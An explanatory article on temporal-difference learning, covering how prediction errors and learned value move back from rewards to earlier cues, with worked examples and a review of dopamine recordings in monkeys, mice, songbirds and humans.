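# How learned value moves back to earlier predictors in temporal-difference learning

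## Reward, value and prediction error

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a way of learning to predict reward from experience. An animal or program that learns this way corrects each prediction by comparing it with the one it makes a moment later. Events that come before a reward therefore gain value, and in time so do the events that come before those. Neuroscientists took up the idea in the 1990s to explain why dopamine neurons respond to a reward at first but, after learning, respond to the cue that comes before it. It is still the leading explanation. The process also matters for AI safety because, in an AI that learned this way, value that its designers meant for one concept would tend to spread to whatever thoughts and plans regularly came before it.

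Dog owners can see this process as a new dog learns to expect walks. At first the dog ignores the lead. After some weeks of walks, it comes running when the lead rattles, and some weeks later it gets up when its owner goes to look for shoes. The lead and the shoes are no use to the dog in themselves and matter only because a walk follows.

### The quantities and the update rule

A *state* is whatever the learner represents as its present situation, such as the shoes coming out, the lead rattling or the door being open. At each time step the learner is in some state and receives a *reward*, r, a number that measures how good the present moment is and comes from outside the learned predictions. At most steps r is zero, and in the dog's case it becomes positive only once the walk begins.

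What the learner tries to predict is all the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. That sum is the *discounted return*:

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the discounted return. *Value*, V, is the learned prediction of the discounted return from a given state. The rattle of the lead brings no reward itself but can still have a high value. Unlike reward, value is an estimate, so it can be wrong.

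The learner could wait to see how much reward arrives and then correct its estimate, but the sum has a structure that makes waiting unnecessary. Everything after the first term is just γ times the return from the next state. If the predictions were right, then, V(now) would on average equal r + γV(next). Any gap between the two is an error, and the learner can work it out one step later:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

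This is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. The term r is what has just arrived, γV(next) is what now seems to lie ahead, marked down for one step of delay, and V(now) is what the learner had expected before it knew either. A positive δ means that things look better than predicted, and a negative δ that they look worse. The learner then corrects the earlier estimate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

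The *learning rate* α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects in one go. Suppose that the shoes have a value of 0.2 and the lead a value of 0.5, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. The owner puts on the shoes and then picks up the lead. No reward has arrived, so δ is 0 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the value of the shoes rises from 0.2 to 0.225. It would have risen even if the telephone had then rung and there had been no walk at all. (This is the simplest form of the method. A common extension keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states, so that one error can correct several of them.)

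### Learning before the outcome is known

*Bootstrapping* means updating one prediction towards a later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. In *Monte Carlo* learning, the learner instead waits for the whole return and then moves every earlier prediction towards it. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, compares the two using a driver who keeps re-estimating how long the trip home from work will take. The "reward" in this example is minutes elapsed, with no discounting, so higher numbers are worse. The trip takes 43 minutes.

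| Point on the journey | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | +8 | +5 |
| Stuck behind a truck | 30 | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two methods change the estimate in opposite directions. A Monte Carlo learner raises the estimate it made at the car because the whole trip took longer than expected. A TD learner lowers it because the highway went faster than expected, and the truck that came later affects only the estimates next to it. The TD errors over the whole trip add up to 13, which is the Monte Carlo error at the office door. With discounting, each later error is multiplied by γ for each step of delay before it is added. The equality is exact if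 the estimates stay fixed during the trip, and approximate if the learner changes them only a little.

Bootstrapping helps most clearly when part of the route is already familiar. In one of the chapter's exercises, a driver moves to a new office but joins the highway at the same place as before. The old estimates from the highway onwards are still good, so they provide a sound target for the unfamiliar first leg on the first day, before the driver has ever arrived home from the new office. A new state can thus gain value from a familiar state that follows it, before any final outcome. But the target is itself an estimate. If the highway estimate is wrong, the error passes to the estimate for the new office and lasts until further trips have corrected both.

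### What the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves out

Before TD learning existed, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for learning from errors in 1972. In the notation of *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, the rule is ΔV = α(λ − ΣV), where λ is the size of the outcome on a trial (λ has a different meaning in TD learning) and ΣV is the combined prediction from all the cues present. The rule explains an effect called blocking. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe blocking with a rat that has learned that food follows a light. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already fully predicts the food, so the error, λ − ΣV, is zero.

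However, the rule treats a trial as one event. *SSCC TD*, a paper on how TD models represent stimuli, points out that the rule marks a stimulus only as present or absent on a trial, whereas the usual TD model spreads it over a series of time steps. Without steps inside the trial, the rule has no V(next) and can predict how much food will come but not when. It also predicts no learning about a cue followed only by another cue, although animals do learn about such cues, an effect known as secondary conditioning. TD learning covers both cases with the same equation, because a rise in predicted value contributes to δ just as a reward does.

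### Three observations about dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. The dopamine neurons relevant here are in two regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres spread widely through the striatum and the frontal cortex. At rest, the neurons fire three to five impulses a second. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that their *phasic* responses, short bursts above this background rate, start within a tenth of a second of an event and last less than two tenths. Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers, then at the University of Fribourg, recorded these bursts from single neurons in awake monkeys.

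Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards. *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons* (Schultz, 1998) reports that about 75% of them fired a burst when a monkey reached into a covered box and touched a hidden morsel of food. They did not do so when the monkey searched an empty box or touched the bare wire that otherwise held the food, which rules out movement and touch as the cause.

Training changes when dopamine neurons fire. In one task, a monkey touched a lever when a small light came on and then received juice. Early in training, the neurons fired at the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. Between 55% and 70% of dopamine neurons respond to trained cues of this kind. Even after months of experiments, a drop of juice given outside the task still produced a burst of firing, so the neurons had not lost their sensitivity to juice.

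When the trained monkey got no juice, either because it made a mistake or because the experimenter withheld it, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. This dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the brain must have been keeping track of the delay.

### The match with the TD error

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed that phasic dopamine is the TD error, with bursts signalling positive errors and dips signalling negative ones. Read Montague recalled to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the study seven times. The 1997 article by Schultz and his two co-authors presented the proposal alongside the three recordings to a general scientific readership.

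Let the reward be 1 and ignore discounting. Before training, every value is zero, so when the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, a burst. After training, the light has a value of 1. When it comes on, the learner moves from a state with value 0 to a state with value 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, a burst. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, no response. If the juice fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, a dip. Comparing the reward received with the reward expected is enough to explain the responses to the juice and the dip when it is missing. Explaining the burst at the light requires the V(next) term, so the response to the trained cue supports TD learning in particular.

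More complex tasks tested the proposal further. In one, an instruction light showed which of two levers to press and a trigger light showed when. If the trigger came exactly one second after the instruction, the neurons fired only at the instruction. If the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, they fired at the trigger as well. Montague and colleagues reproduced both patterns in simulation, because the model cannot cancel the response to an event whose timing it cannot predict. Later work compared the size of the neurons' responses with the TD error, as well as the sign. Schultz cites a task with several successive rewards in which the responses closely followed the TD error computed from the sum of the remaining rewards.

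The model's weak point is how it represents time. To predict juice at a given moment, it needs the light to produce a separate signal, with its own value, for every time step after the light comes on. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. Montague and his co-authors had predicted that an early reward would produce a burst at the new time and a dip at the old one, though they warned that the dip depended on how the model represents time. When this was tested soon afterward, the burst occurred but the dip did not. Schultz suggested that an early reward cancels the expectation for the usual moment. The missing dip counts more against the model's simple representation of time than against the error equation, though the experiment tested both together and cannot fully separate them.

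### The error moves, and value extends

People often sum all this up by saying that value moves back from the reward to the cue. The phrase runs together two changes that a simulation in the 1997 article keeps apart. In each trial one cue came at step 10, another at step 20, and a reward of 1 at step 60. On the first trial the TD error was 1 at step 60 and zero elsewhere. After training it was 1 at step 10 and zero elsewhere, so the error had left the reward and appeared at the earliest cue. Value did something else. It started at zero throughout and grew until it stood at 1 at every step from the first cue to the reward. The later steps gave nothing up when the earlier ones gained. (Discounting would turn this plateau into a slope that rises towards the reward.)

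The dip in firing when the juice is omitted is the best sign that the same holds in the monkeys. A missing drop of juice can produce a negative prediction error only if the learner still predicts juice at that moment, so the state just before the reward must have kept its value even though the reward no longer caused a burst. The lack of a burst shows that the juice was expected and doesn't imply that it had lost its worth.

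While a monkey waits for juice after a cue, value is high but steady, so the TD error δ stays near zero because it depends only on the change from one step to the next. Schultz and two co-workers noted in 1993 that dopamine neurons did not keep firing during this wait, and took this as a sign that the neurons do not encode expectation. Montague and colleagues replied that the neurons should be quiet during the wait if they signal a TD error.

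Value that has moved back to a cue does not disappear as soon as the reward stops. In another of their simulations, the reward stopped permanently after trial 70. The error became negative at the time the reward had been due, and each lowered prediction then reduced the one before it, back towards the cue. The burst at the cue did not disappear until about trial 120, some fifty trials after the last reward.

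## How the prediction error moves from reward to cue, trial by trial

A trial with three states is short enough to work out by hand. The states are a light, an early wait and a late wait, after which a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. The learning rate α is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all three values start at zero. The learner keeps no eligibility trace, so each error corrects only the value of the state the learner has just left. We assume for now that the moment before the light always has a value of zero.

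| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error on entering the early wait | Error on entering the late wait | Error at the reward | Values afterwards (light, early wait, late wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.3125, 0.6875, 0.9375 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.945, 0.989, 0.999 |

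On trial 1 the reward is completely unpredicted, so the error is 1. This error raises the value of the late wait to 0.5. The other two values stay at 0 because each of those states led only to another state worth 0. On trial 2 the learner moves from the early wait, worth 0, to the late wait, worth 0.5. This produces an error of 0.5 before the reward arrives and raises the value of the early wait to 0.25. The error at the reward falls to 0.5. Value moves back one state per trial, so the light first gains value on trial 3, and the first error at the light's onset comes on trial 4.

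After n trials, the value of a state k steps before the reward equals the chance of at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The light is three steps before the reward, so with α = 0.5 its value after four trials is the chance of at least three heads in four tosses of a fair coin, which is 5/16, or 0.3125. The error therefore takes about k/α trials to travel k steps, and it spreads out on the way.

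Montague and colleagues simulated a longer version, with 13 steps between cue and reward and a learning rate of 0.3. By the coin rule, about half the error should have reached the cue after 43 trials and more than nine-tenths after 60. The shift took about 60 trials in their simulation, even though they withheld the reward on every fifteenth trial. Midway through, each step would have held less than a fifth of the error. They pointed out that if a neuron's firing changes visibly only when the error exceeds some threshold, an experimenter might see the burst fade at the reward and later appear at the cue without seeing it in between.

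### The total stays the same

In every row of the table the four errors add up to 1. Written out in full, the sum is

[V(light) − 0] + [V(early) − V(light)] + [V(late) − V(early)] + [1 − V(late)] = 1

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the values cancel and only the reward remains. This holds exactly even though the learner changes its values during the trial, because it updates a state's value only after leaving that state. More generally, the errors on any trial add up to the reward received minus the value of the moment before the trial began. As long as that value is zero, learning can change when the errors occur but not their sum.

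With γ at 0.9, the prediction errors, each discounted for its delay, add up to 0.9³, or 0.729, on every trial. After training, the only error occurs at the onset of the light, so it is smaller than the error the reward first produced.

The rule also holds when an expected reward fails to arrive. If this happens on trial 5, the errors are 0.3125, 0.375, 0.25 and −0.9375, which add up to zero, the reward received. The value of the late wait drops to about 0.47. Because of this drop, the learner makes an error of −0.34 on entering the late wait on trial 6, even though the reward is back. The negative error is moving back towards the light, as the original positive error did.

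Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, simulated a task in which a cue leads to reward on only half the trials. Each trial creates a new positive or negative error at the time of the reward, while errors from recent trials are still moving back toward the cue. These errors cancel when averaged over many trials, but on any single trial several of them occur between the cue and the reward.

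### Why the error stops at the cue

The example assumed that the moment before the light has no value. This assumption needs a reason, because the prediction error at the light's onset raises the value of the state before it.

Waiting keeps a low value because the light usually doesn't appear. Suppose that the light has a 1 in 100 chance of coming on at each step of waiting, and that γ is 0.9. Counting only the next reward, the light is worth 0.81. The value of waiting then settles at about 0.07. At that value, the error is about +0.66 when the light appears and about −0.007 on each of the far more common steps when it doesn't. These errors balance on average, so the value of waiting stops rising and the error at the light remains almost as large as before. To cancel that error, the learner would need a high-valued state just before the light, but the step before the light looks like every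 other step of waiting.

This argument depends on discounting. If γ is exactly 1, a reward that is sure to come eventually is worth as much after a thousand steps as after three, so waiting would be as valuable as the light. Models without discounting avoid this by counting only the reward from within a trial, up to its end, as in the definition Schultz and colleagues used.

The light's arrival becomes predictable if it always comes on exactly four steps after each reward and the learner can tell those steps apart. The last step of the gap now always leads to the light, so it gains value. The step before that gains value next, and so on back to the previous reward. With γ at 0.9, the values of the four gap steps settle at 1.02, 1.13, 1.26 and 1.40, followed by 1.55 for the light, 1.73 for the early wait and 1.92 for the late wait. (The values are above 1 because each now includes rewards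 from later trials.) Every prediction error in the cycle is then zero. The light still has a high value, but the only remaining surprise is whatever signals that a session is about to start. This may partly explain why monkeys' dopamine responses to a cue weaken after very long training.

Schultz and colleagues predicted that the neurons' response would move to the "earliest consistent cue". The background value is the value of waiting when nothing has yet happened. More precisely, then, the *earliest reliable cue* is the first event after which the expected discounted reward, given everything the learner can distinguish, is higher than the background value. Because it is the first such event, no earlier state has predicted it, and its arrival produces the jump in value. It doesn't have to guarantee the reward, only make it more likely.

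Which cue is the earliest reliable one depends on the learner. If the apparatus clicks half a second before the light and the monkey can hear the click, the click is the earliest reliable cue, even if the experimenter intended the cue to be the light.

### A cue that only sometimes leads to another

Suppose cue A is followed by cue B on half of all trials. B is always followed by a reward of 1, and there is no reward without B. If we ignore discounting, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.5. After training, the prediction errors are as follows.

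| | When A appears | When B is due | When the reward is due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B appears | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B does not appear | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The error at A is 0.5 because A raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. The error at B is also 0.5 because B raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, even though B on its own guarantees the reward. If B sometimes appeared without A, the error at B on those trials would be 1. The error at a cue measures how much the cue changes the expected reward, which can be much less than the cue's value. The error at the reward is zero in both rows because the learner already predicts correctly by then whether the reward will come.

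The errors at B persist however long training lasts, because the learner cannot tell from A whether B will follow. They average to zero, so they don't shift the value of A in the long run, but they do make it fluctuate. With α at 0.5, a trial with B raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75, and a trial without B lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. A smaller α keeps the value closer to 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies when a single cue leads directly to an uncertain reward. Niv and colleagues simulated five cues that led to reward with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a TD model without discounting, the average error at each cue's onset equals the probability of reward after that cue. They noted that dopamine responses in monkeys rose with this probability in nearly the same way.

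If B always follows A, its arrival adds no information, so its error is zero. Its absence can still produce an error. Schultz and colleagues proposed testing this in a monkey trained on one light, then a second light, then juice. After training, the neurons should respond only to the first light. If the second light is left out on one trial, their firing should fall below its resting rate at the moment that light was due. In the model, the size of this dip depends on what the missing light implies. If it means no juice will come, the error is −1. If the juice then comes anyway, it produces an error of +1, and the errors over the trial still sum to 1.

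### Blocking

The three-state learner can't reproduce blocking, in which a rat fails to learn about a sound added to a light that already predicts food. The learner keeps a separate value for every state, so it would treat "light with sound" as a new state with a value of zero and have to learn that state's value anew.

Blocking requires a learner that adds up the contributions of the cues present to make its prediction, so that V = w(light) + w(sound). Each error then changes the contribution of every cue that was present in the state just left. After training with the light alone, w(light) is 1 and w(sound) is 0. When the two cues come on together, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, an error of 1. This error corrects the prediction from the moment before, when neither cue was on, so it leaves w(sound) unchanged. The errors that could change w(sound) come later, between the onset and the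 food, and all of them are zero because the light already predicts the food in full. If both cues had been new, their weights would have risen together and ended at 0.5 each.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used a blocking procedure in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*. They found that dopamine neurons' responses to cues depended on whether the reward had produced a prediction error, not just on whether cue and reward had occurred together.

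So far TD learning agrees with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but the two differ if the sound starts a step before the light and stays on. The sound is then already present when the light's onset produces an error of 1, so w(sound) rises to 0.5 (with α = 0.5 and no discounting). Light and sound together now predict 1.5, but the food is worth only 1, so it produces an error of −0.5, which lowers each weight by 0.25. After one trial, the sound's weight is 0.25 and the light's is 0.75. On each further trial, the light loses a quarter of its remaining weight and the sound gains the same amount, so the sound's weight approaches 1 as the light's approaches 0. E. James Kehoe and two colleagues tested this prediction on rabbits in 1987, and the results agreed with it.

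This is consistent with value spreading backwards without draining from later states, because the total prediction once the light is on is still 1 after every trial. Each cue's contribution to that prediction changes, and the change shows up when the experimenter presents the light alone.

### Prediction without causation

The TD error has no term for causation, so a cue can gain value without causing the reward. In the monkeys' task, the experimenter's equipment produces both the light and the juice, and the light gains value because it reliably comes first. Montague and colleagues noted that their model does not distinguish between learning that one stimulus predicts another and learning that a stimulus predicts reward.

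A cause can also fail to gain value. Suppose that after training, an experimenter rewires the apparatus so that the sound opens the juice valve, while the light still comes on at the same moment as the sound. The sound now causes the juice but gains no value because, as in blocking, the light already predicts the juice. TD learning can distinguish the two only if they sometimes occur separately. If the sound occurred alone and juice followed, the error at the juice would be 1, and the sound would start to gain value. If the light came on alone and no juice followed, the error would be −1, and the light would start to lose value.

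The learner can also discard cues that predict nothing. Montague and colleagues gave their model a cue unconnected with reward and assigned random positive values to the 60 steps after its onset. The last step led to nothing, so its value fell first. This reduced the value of the step before it, and the decline continued backward until it reached the cue's onset after about 120 trials. Until then, the cue's onset still produced a positive prediction error.

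Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that the TD error is a single number that neurons broadcast widely, and that it carries no information about which stimulus or kind of reward caused the surprise. They suggested that an animal learning only from this number might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain probably work out what the reward was.

### What counts as a state

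All of these results assume that the learner divides the time within a trial into distinct states. Schultz and colleagues argued that a model with only one weight per cue could not represent both when the cue occurred and when the reward was due.

If the learner treats the whole wait between light and reward as one state, the error moves from the reward to the light's onset without appearing at any time in between. The value stays the same throughout the wait, so without discounting there is no error during it. The reward produces an error of 1 on the first trial and 0.5 on the second, while the light's onset produces 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The total is still 1, and the error still ends up at the cue. If the reward then fails to arrive while the light stays on, the learner cannot detect that the expected time has passed, so the error does not dip when the reward was due.

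Discounting makes this worse because a single value has to cover every moment of the wait, even though the reward is nearer at the end than at the start. With three steps and γ at 0.9, the value settles at about 0.83. Each step within the wait then produces an error of about −0.08, and the reward keeps producing an error of about 0.17 indefinitely.

The number of trials also depends on the number of states. Dividing the same delay into thirty short steps instead of three would make the shift take about ten times as many trials at the same learning rate. The model therefore predicts how many trials the shift should take only once someone specifies how finely the brain divides the delay. Models in which the brain learns that division make different predictions.

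The states must also carry enough information. TD learning assumes that what comes next depends only on the present state, which is known as the *Markov* assumption. Suppose a red light always leads to reward and a green light never does, but the wait after both looks the same to the learner. If the two lights are equally common, the wait is worth 0.5 on average. Each light takes its value from the wait, so both lights also settle around 0.5, even though only the red one leads to reward.

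## Recordings that looked for the backward shift

In the three-state example, most of the error in the middle of training occurs during the delay between the light and the reward, with three-quarters of it there on trial 4. If dopamine neurons signal an error of this kind, recordings made throughout training should show a response first at the reward, then late in the delay, then earlier in the delay, and finally at the cue. Montague and colleagues made their proposal in 1996, and by 2020 researchers had still not found the intermediate stages in dopamine recordings.

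### Two snapshots with nothing between them

Most of the early evidence, including Schultz's recordings from monkeys, compared animals before and after training. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, adds that the response to the reward shrinks as learning goes on. Other researchers measured dopamine concentration in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on how dopamine signals fit TD theory, reports that dopamine there also peaked at the reward before training and at the onset of the cue afterwards.

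Few experimenters recorded during learning. Those who did saw the response at the reward fade and the response at the cue grow, but they did not see a response move back from the reward to the cue.

This was awkward for TD learning because a learner that doesn't bootstrap would produce the same pattern. In the table, a Monte Carlo learner, which updates only after the final outcome, gets the same light, waits and reward as the TD learner, and both have a learning rate of 0.5. Each cell lists the TD errors at the light, the early wait, the late wait and the reward, calculated from the learner's current values.

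| Trial | TD learner | Monte Carlo learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75, 0, 0, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.875, 0, 0, 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.910, 0.070, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.998, 0, 0, 0.002 |

The error at the reward is the same for both learners on every trial, and with enough training the errors at the light become the same too. The learners differ most clearly in their errors during the delay, and only while they are still learning. Recordings made only before and after training therefore cannot show whether the brain bootstraps.

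Some TD models don't predict a visible shift. A learner that treats the whole delay as one state shows no error in the middle. A long eligibility trace makes a TD learner behave much like a Monte Carlo one, which is how Pan and colleagues (2005) explained their recordings from rats. The missing stages were therefore evidence against only the simple step-by-step model. But that model had made the theory famous, and the gradual shift was its most distinctive prediction. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) note that the shift's absence, together with other puzzling observations, encouraged theories that reject TD learning as a full account of dopamine.

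The shift may also have occurred without being detected, as Montague and colleagues had warned. A resting dopamine neuron usually fires no impulses in any given tenth of a second, so a full burst is easy to see, but a tenth of a burst in each of ten successive intervals is hard to see on a single trial. Researchers usually average many trials to reveal such small responses, but this blurs a response whose timing varies slightly from trial to trial. Averaging across animals blurs it further because some learn faster than others.

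### Three weeks of recording and no clear shift

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) followed mice for three weeks from their first day of training. They used a virus to make dopamine neurons produce GCaMP6m, a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active, and collected the light through optical fibres in the striatum. This method, fibre photometry, records the combined activity of many nerve fibres and can follow the same site for weeks. The mice smelled an odour for one second, waited another second and then received water.

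The researchers placed 25 of their 65 fibres in the ventral striatum and 24 in the tail of the striatum, at its posterior end. Dopamine fibres in the tail responded strongly to any new odour, and this response weakened with experience. In the ventral striatum, a new odour produced no response until the mice had learned that water followed it. Anyone studying the backward shift could mistake a response to novelty on the first day for learned value, but the response to the odour in the ventral striatum had to come from learning.

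There, the response to the odour grew as the mice learned, and the response to the water shrank. But Amo and colleagues later noted that the recordings showed no clear shift from one to the other.

In the model, the error leaves the reward well before it reaches the cue. With twenty steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the error at the reward halves after about seven trials, but it takes about 200 trials for half the error to reach the cue. Between those two points in training, most of the error should occur during the delay between cue and reward.

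Either the signal in the delay was too faint and spread out for the method to detect, or the dopamine response does not follow the model. Two of the four researchers, Naoshige Uchida and Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida, had also worked on the 2020 study. They suspected the method, because GCaMP6m brightens and fades slowly, and with only two seconds between the start of the odour and the water, separate responses could merge.

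### A response that moves through the delay

Amo and colleagues' main change was to lengthen the delay between odour and water. Mice with no previous training smelled an odour for one second and received water two seconds after it ended. The researchers also used a different sensor, which glows when dopamine itself binds to it, and placed it in the ventral striatum.

Over several sessions, the mice began to lick in anticipation of the water. The dopamine response to the odour grew and the response to the water shrank. Water that came without warning still produced a large response, so the sensor had not worn out and the mice had not lost interest in water.

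The new result was that dopamine activity during the delay moved earlier over training. Early in training, dopamine was significantly higher late in the delay than early in it. After training, the response came immediately after the odour began. The researchers measured when dopamine peaked on each trial before the water arrived. They fitted a curve to these times for each mouse and excluded the later trials, in which the peak had stopped moving. In the remaining trials, the peak moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. It moved earlier in every mouse, and so did the time at which dopamine began to rise.

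At 4 milliseconds per trial, the peak takes about 250 trials to move by one second. In the simple model, the error moves on each trial by about the learning rate α times the length of one step. The recordings therefore constrain the product of the two, but they can't distinguish a learning rate of 0.1 with 40-millisecond steps from a rate of 0.4 with 10-millisecond steps.

Next, the researchers tested mice with more than twelve days of training. They began giving water after an odour that had never led to anything. The mice learned to lick for it within the first session, and the dopamine peak again moved backwards, this time faster. The same happened when water replaced the unpleasant puff of air that had followed another odour. In the model, a higher learning rate or longer steps could make the peak move faster, and experienced mice might well differ from beginners in both.

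When trained mice smelled a new odour, dopamine rose slightly at the odour from the start, presumably because previous odours had led to water. A second peak appeared late in the delay and moved earlier over the session. An analysis that kept only the largest peak on each trial could easily have missed this shift. Many earlier experiments used new cues in trained animals, which may be one reason they found no shift.

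A sloping line through the peak times does not prove that the response moved gradually earlier, because the line would slope the same way if the response came either late or early on each trial and early responses became more common. The stronger evidence is that dopamine rose late in the delay, before the water, and then stopped doing so as training continued. A shrinking response to water and a growing response to the odour would not explain this on their own.

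### Licking, movement and slow sensors

In photometry, the fibre can shift slightly when the animal moves, which changes the measured light. Electrical recording of single neurons does not have this weakness. The mice's heads were fixed in place, so licking was the main source of movement, and licking also changes with learning.

In the experiments with trained mice, Amo and colleagues compared the timing of licks and dopamine peaks. Licking peaked an average of 877 milliseconds after dopamine did, and the first lick came 427 milliseconds after the dopamine peak. The mice licked more as they learned, but the timing of the licks did not shift consistently, and trials with an earlier dopamine peak did not tend to have earlier licks. In some mice, the researchers also measured the light from tdTomato, a red protein whose brightness does not depend on neural activity. Movement of the fibre should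 affect the light from both tdTomato and the dopamine sensor, but the red signal followed a different course and its peaks did not shift.

The slow sensor might also create the appearance of movement, because it takes time to brighten and fade and so smears each response over the moments that follow. The researchers tested this by passing simulated errors through a filter that imitated a slow sensor. With a TD learner, the unfiltered errors formed a very small bump that moved backwards through the delay, and the filter made the bump much easier to see. With a Monte Carlo learner, there was no moving bump with or without the filter.

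Suppose, for example, that the error is 0.1 at each of ten successive steps, and that the sensor's reading is the sum of the last ten steps. The reading reaches 1, the same peak that a single error of 1 would produce, even though that error is ten times as large as each of the small ones. Under Monte Carlo learning, the errors during the delay are all zero, so they add nothing to the reading. The sensor still spreads the response to the cue over later steps, but it doesn't change when the response starts.

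Slow sensors therefore helped to reveal the shift, provided that the delay was long enough to keep the smeared responses apart. The same simulation suggests that the height of the moving peak may greatly exaggerate the underlying change in firing. The simulated TD learner had an eligibility trace, so a visible shift does not show that the brain lacks one. The recordings are evidence against a learner that updates the whole delay at once.

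All the figures above come from the 2020 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2022, and Medical Xpress (2022) quoted the researchers as saying they had established a "long-sought link" between dopamine activity and TD learning. Of the studies described here, this one gives the most direct evidence of a moving error.

### Young birds learning to sing

A young zebra finch learns its song by practising for weeks, with no external cue and no immediate reward. The finished song repeats a fixed sequence of sounds, the *motif*, which lasts about a second. If the bird judges its performance on completing the motif, the end might serve as the reward and the start as the earliest cue.

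Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, looked for a shift in published recordings of 7,029 motifs from five young birds, made between 63 and 91 days after hatching. For each day, they calculated the average time of the dopamine signals within the motif, giving larger signals more weight. This average moved towards the start of the motif by about 4 to 5 milliseconds a day, depending on how the analysis weighted the birds, or between 100 and 140 milliseconds over four weeks.

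However, the average time of the dopamine responses can become earlier even if the timing of each response stays the same. Suppose a bird has two equal responses, one 100 milliseconds into the motif and the other at 700 milliseconds. Their average time, weighted by size, is 400 milliseconds. If the later response falls to half its size, the average moves to 300 milliseconds, although both responses still occur at the same times. Something like this may have happened here. Across the five birds, the response late in the motif fell significantly, but the response early in the motif did not rise significantly. The paper's example bird did show both changes.

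The study therefore measures a gradual change in the balance between late and early dopamine. A prediction error that moved earlier would produce this change, but so would a late response that faded without moving earlier. Xiao and Roberts call their results consistent with a process like TD learning, but do not claim that the birds use the standard algorithm.

They also tested whether dopamine at the edges of the motif still matters once a bird has learned its song. In 17 adults, they used brief pulses of light to suppress dopamine release during singing. The song deteriorated in seven of the ten birds that received the pulses near the start or end of the motif, but in only one of the seven that received them in the middle. The damage often worsened after the pulses had stopped. So the signal seems to help preserve the song. But extra dopamine at the same points produced no detectable change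 in five other birds, which would be surprising if the signal were simply an error that strengthens or weakens whatever came before it.

### Feedback and cues in people

In people, researchers usually have to rely on indirect signals. One is the *reward positivity*, a small positive voltage change over the front and middle of the scalp about a quarter of a second after good news. Many researchers think it reflects a positive prediction error reaching the midcingulate cortex, which receives dopamine signals, but others think it reflects how striking or pleasant the news is.

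For *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) recorded the reward positivity from 73 adults. On each of 240 trials, a participant saw a pair of symbols, chose one and learned whether the choice was correct. The better symbol was correct 80% of the time in one pair and 70% in the other. The researchers compared the first 120 trials with the last 120.

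In the first half, the voltage was about 1.5 microvolts higher after positive feedback than after negative feedback. In the second half, the difference fell to about 0.6 microvolts and was no longer statistically significant. Meanwhile, the voltage after the symbols appeared rose from −2.7 to −1.5 microvolts. Gao and colleagues interpret this as the reward positivity moving from the feedback to the cue.

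This before-and-after difference compares two averages of 120 trials each, so it cannot show whether the response passed through intermediate times. The Monte Carlo learner in the table would produce the same result. The change at the cue could also have a simpler explanation, because the reward positivity overlaps with a negative response to unexpected events, and that response might weaken as the symbols become familiar. Every pair in training contained a symbol that was usually correct, so there was no equally familiar cue without a reward for comparison.

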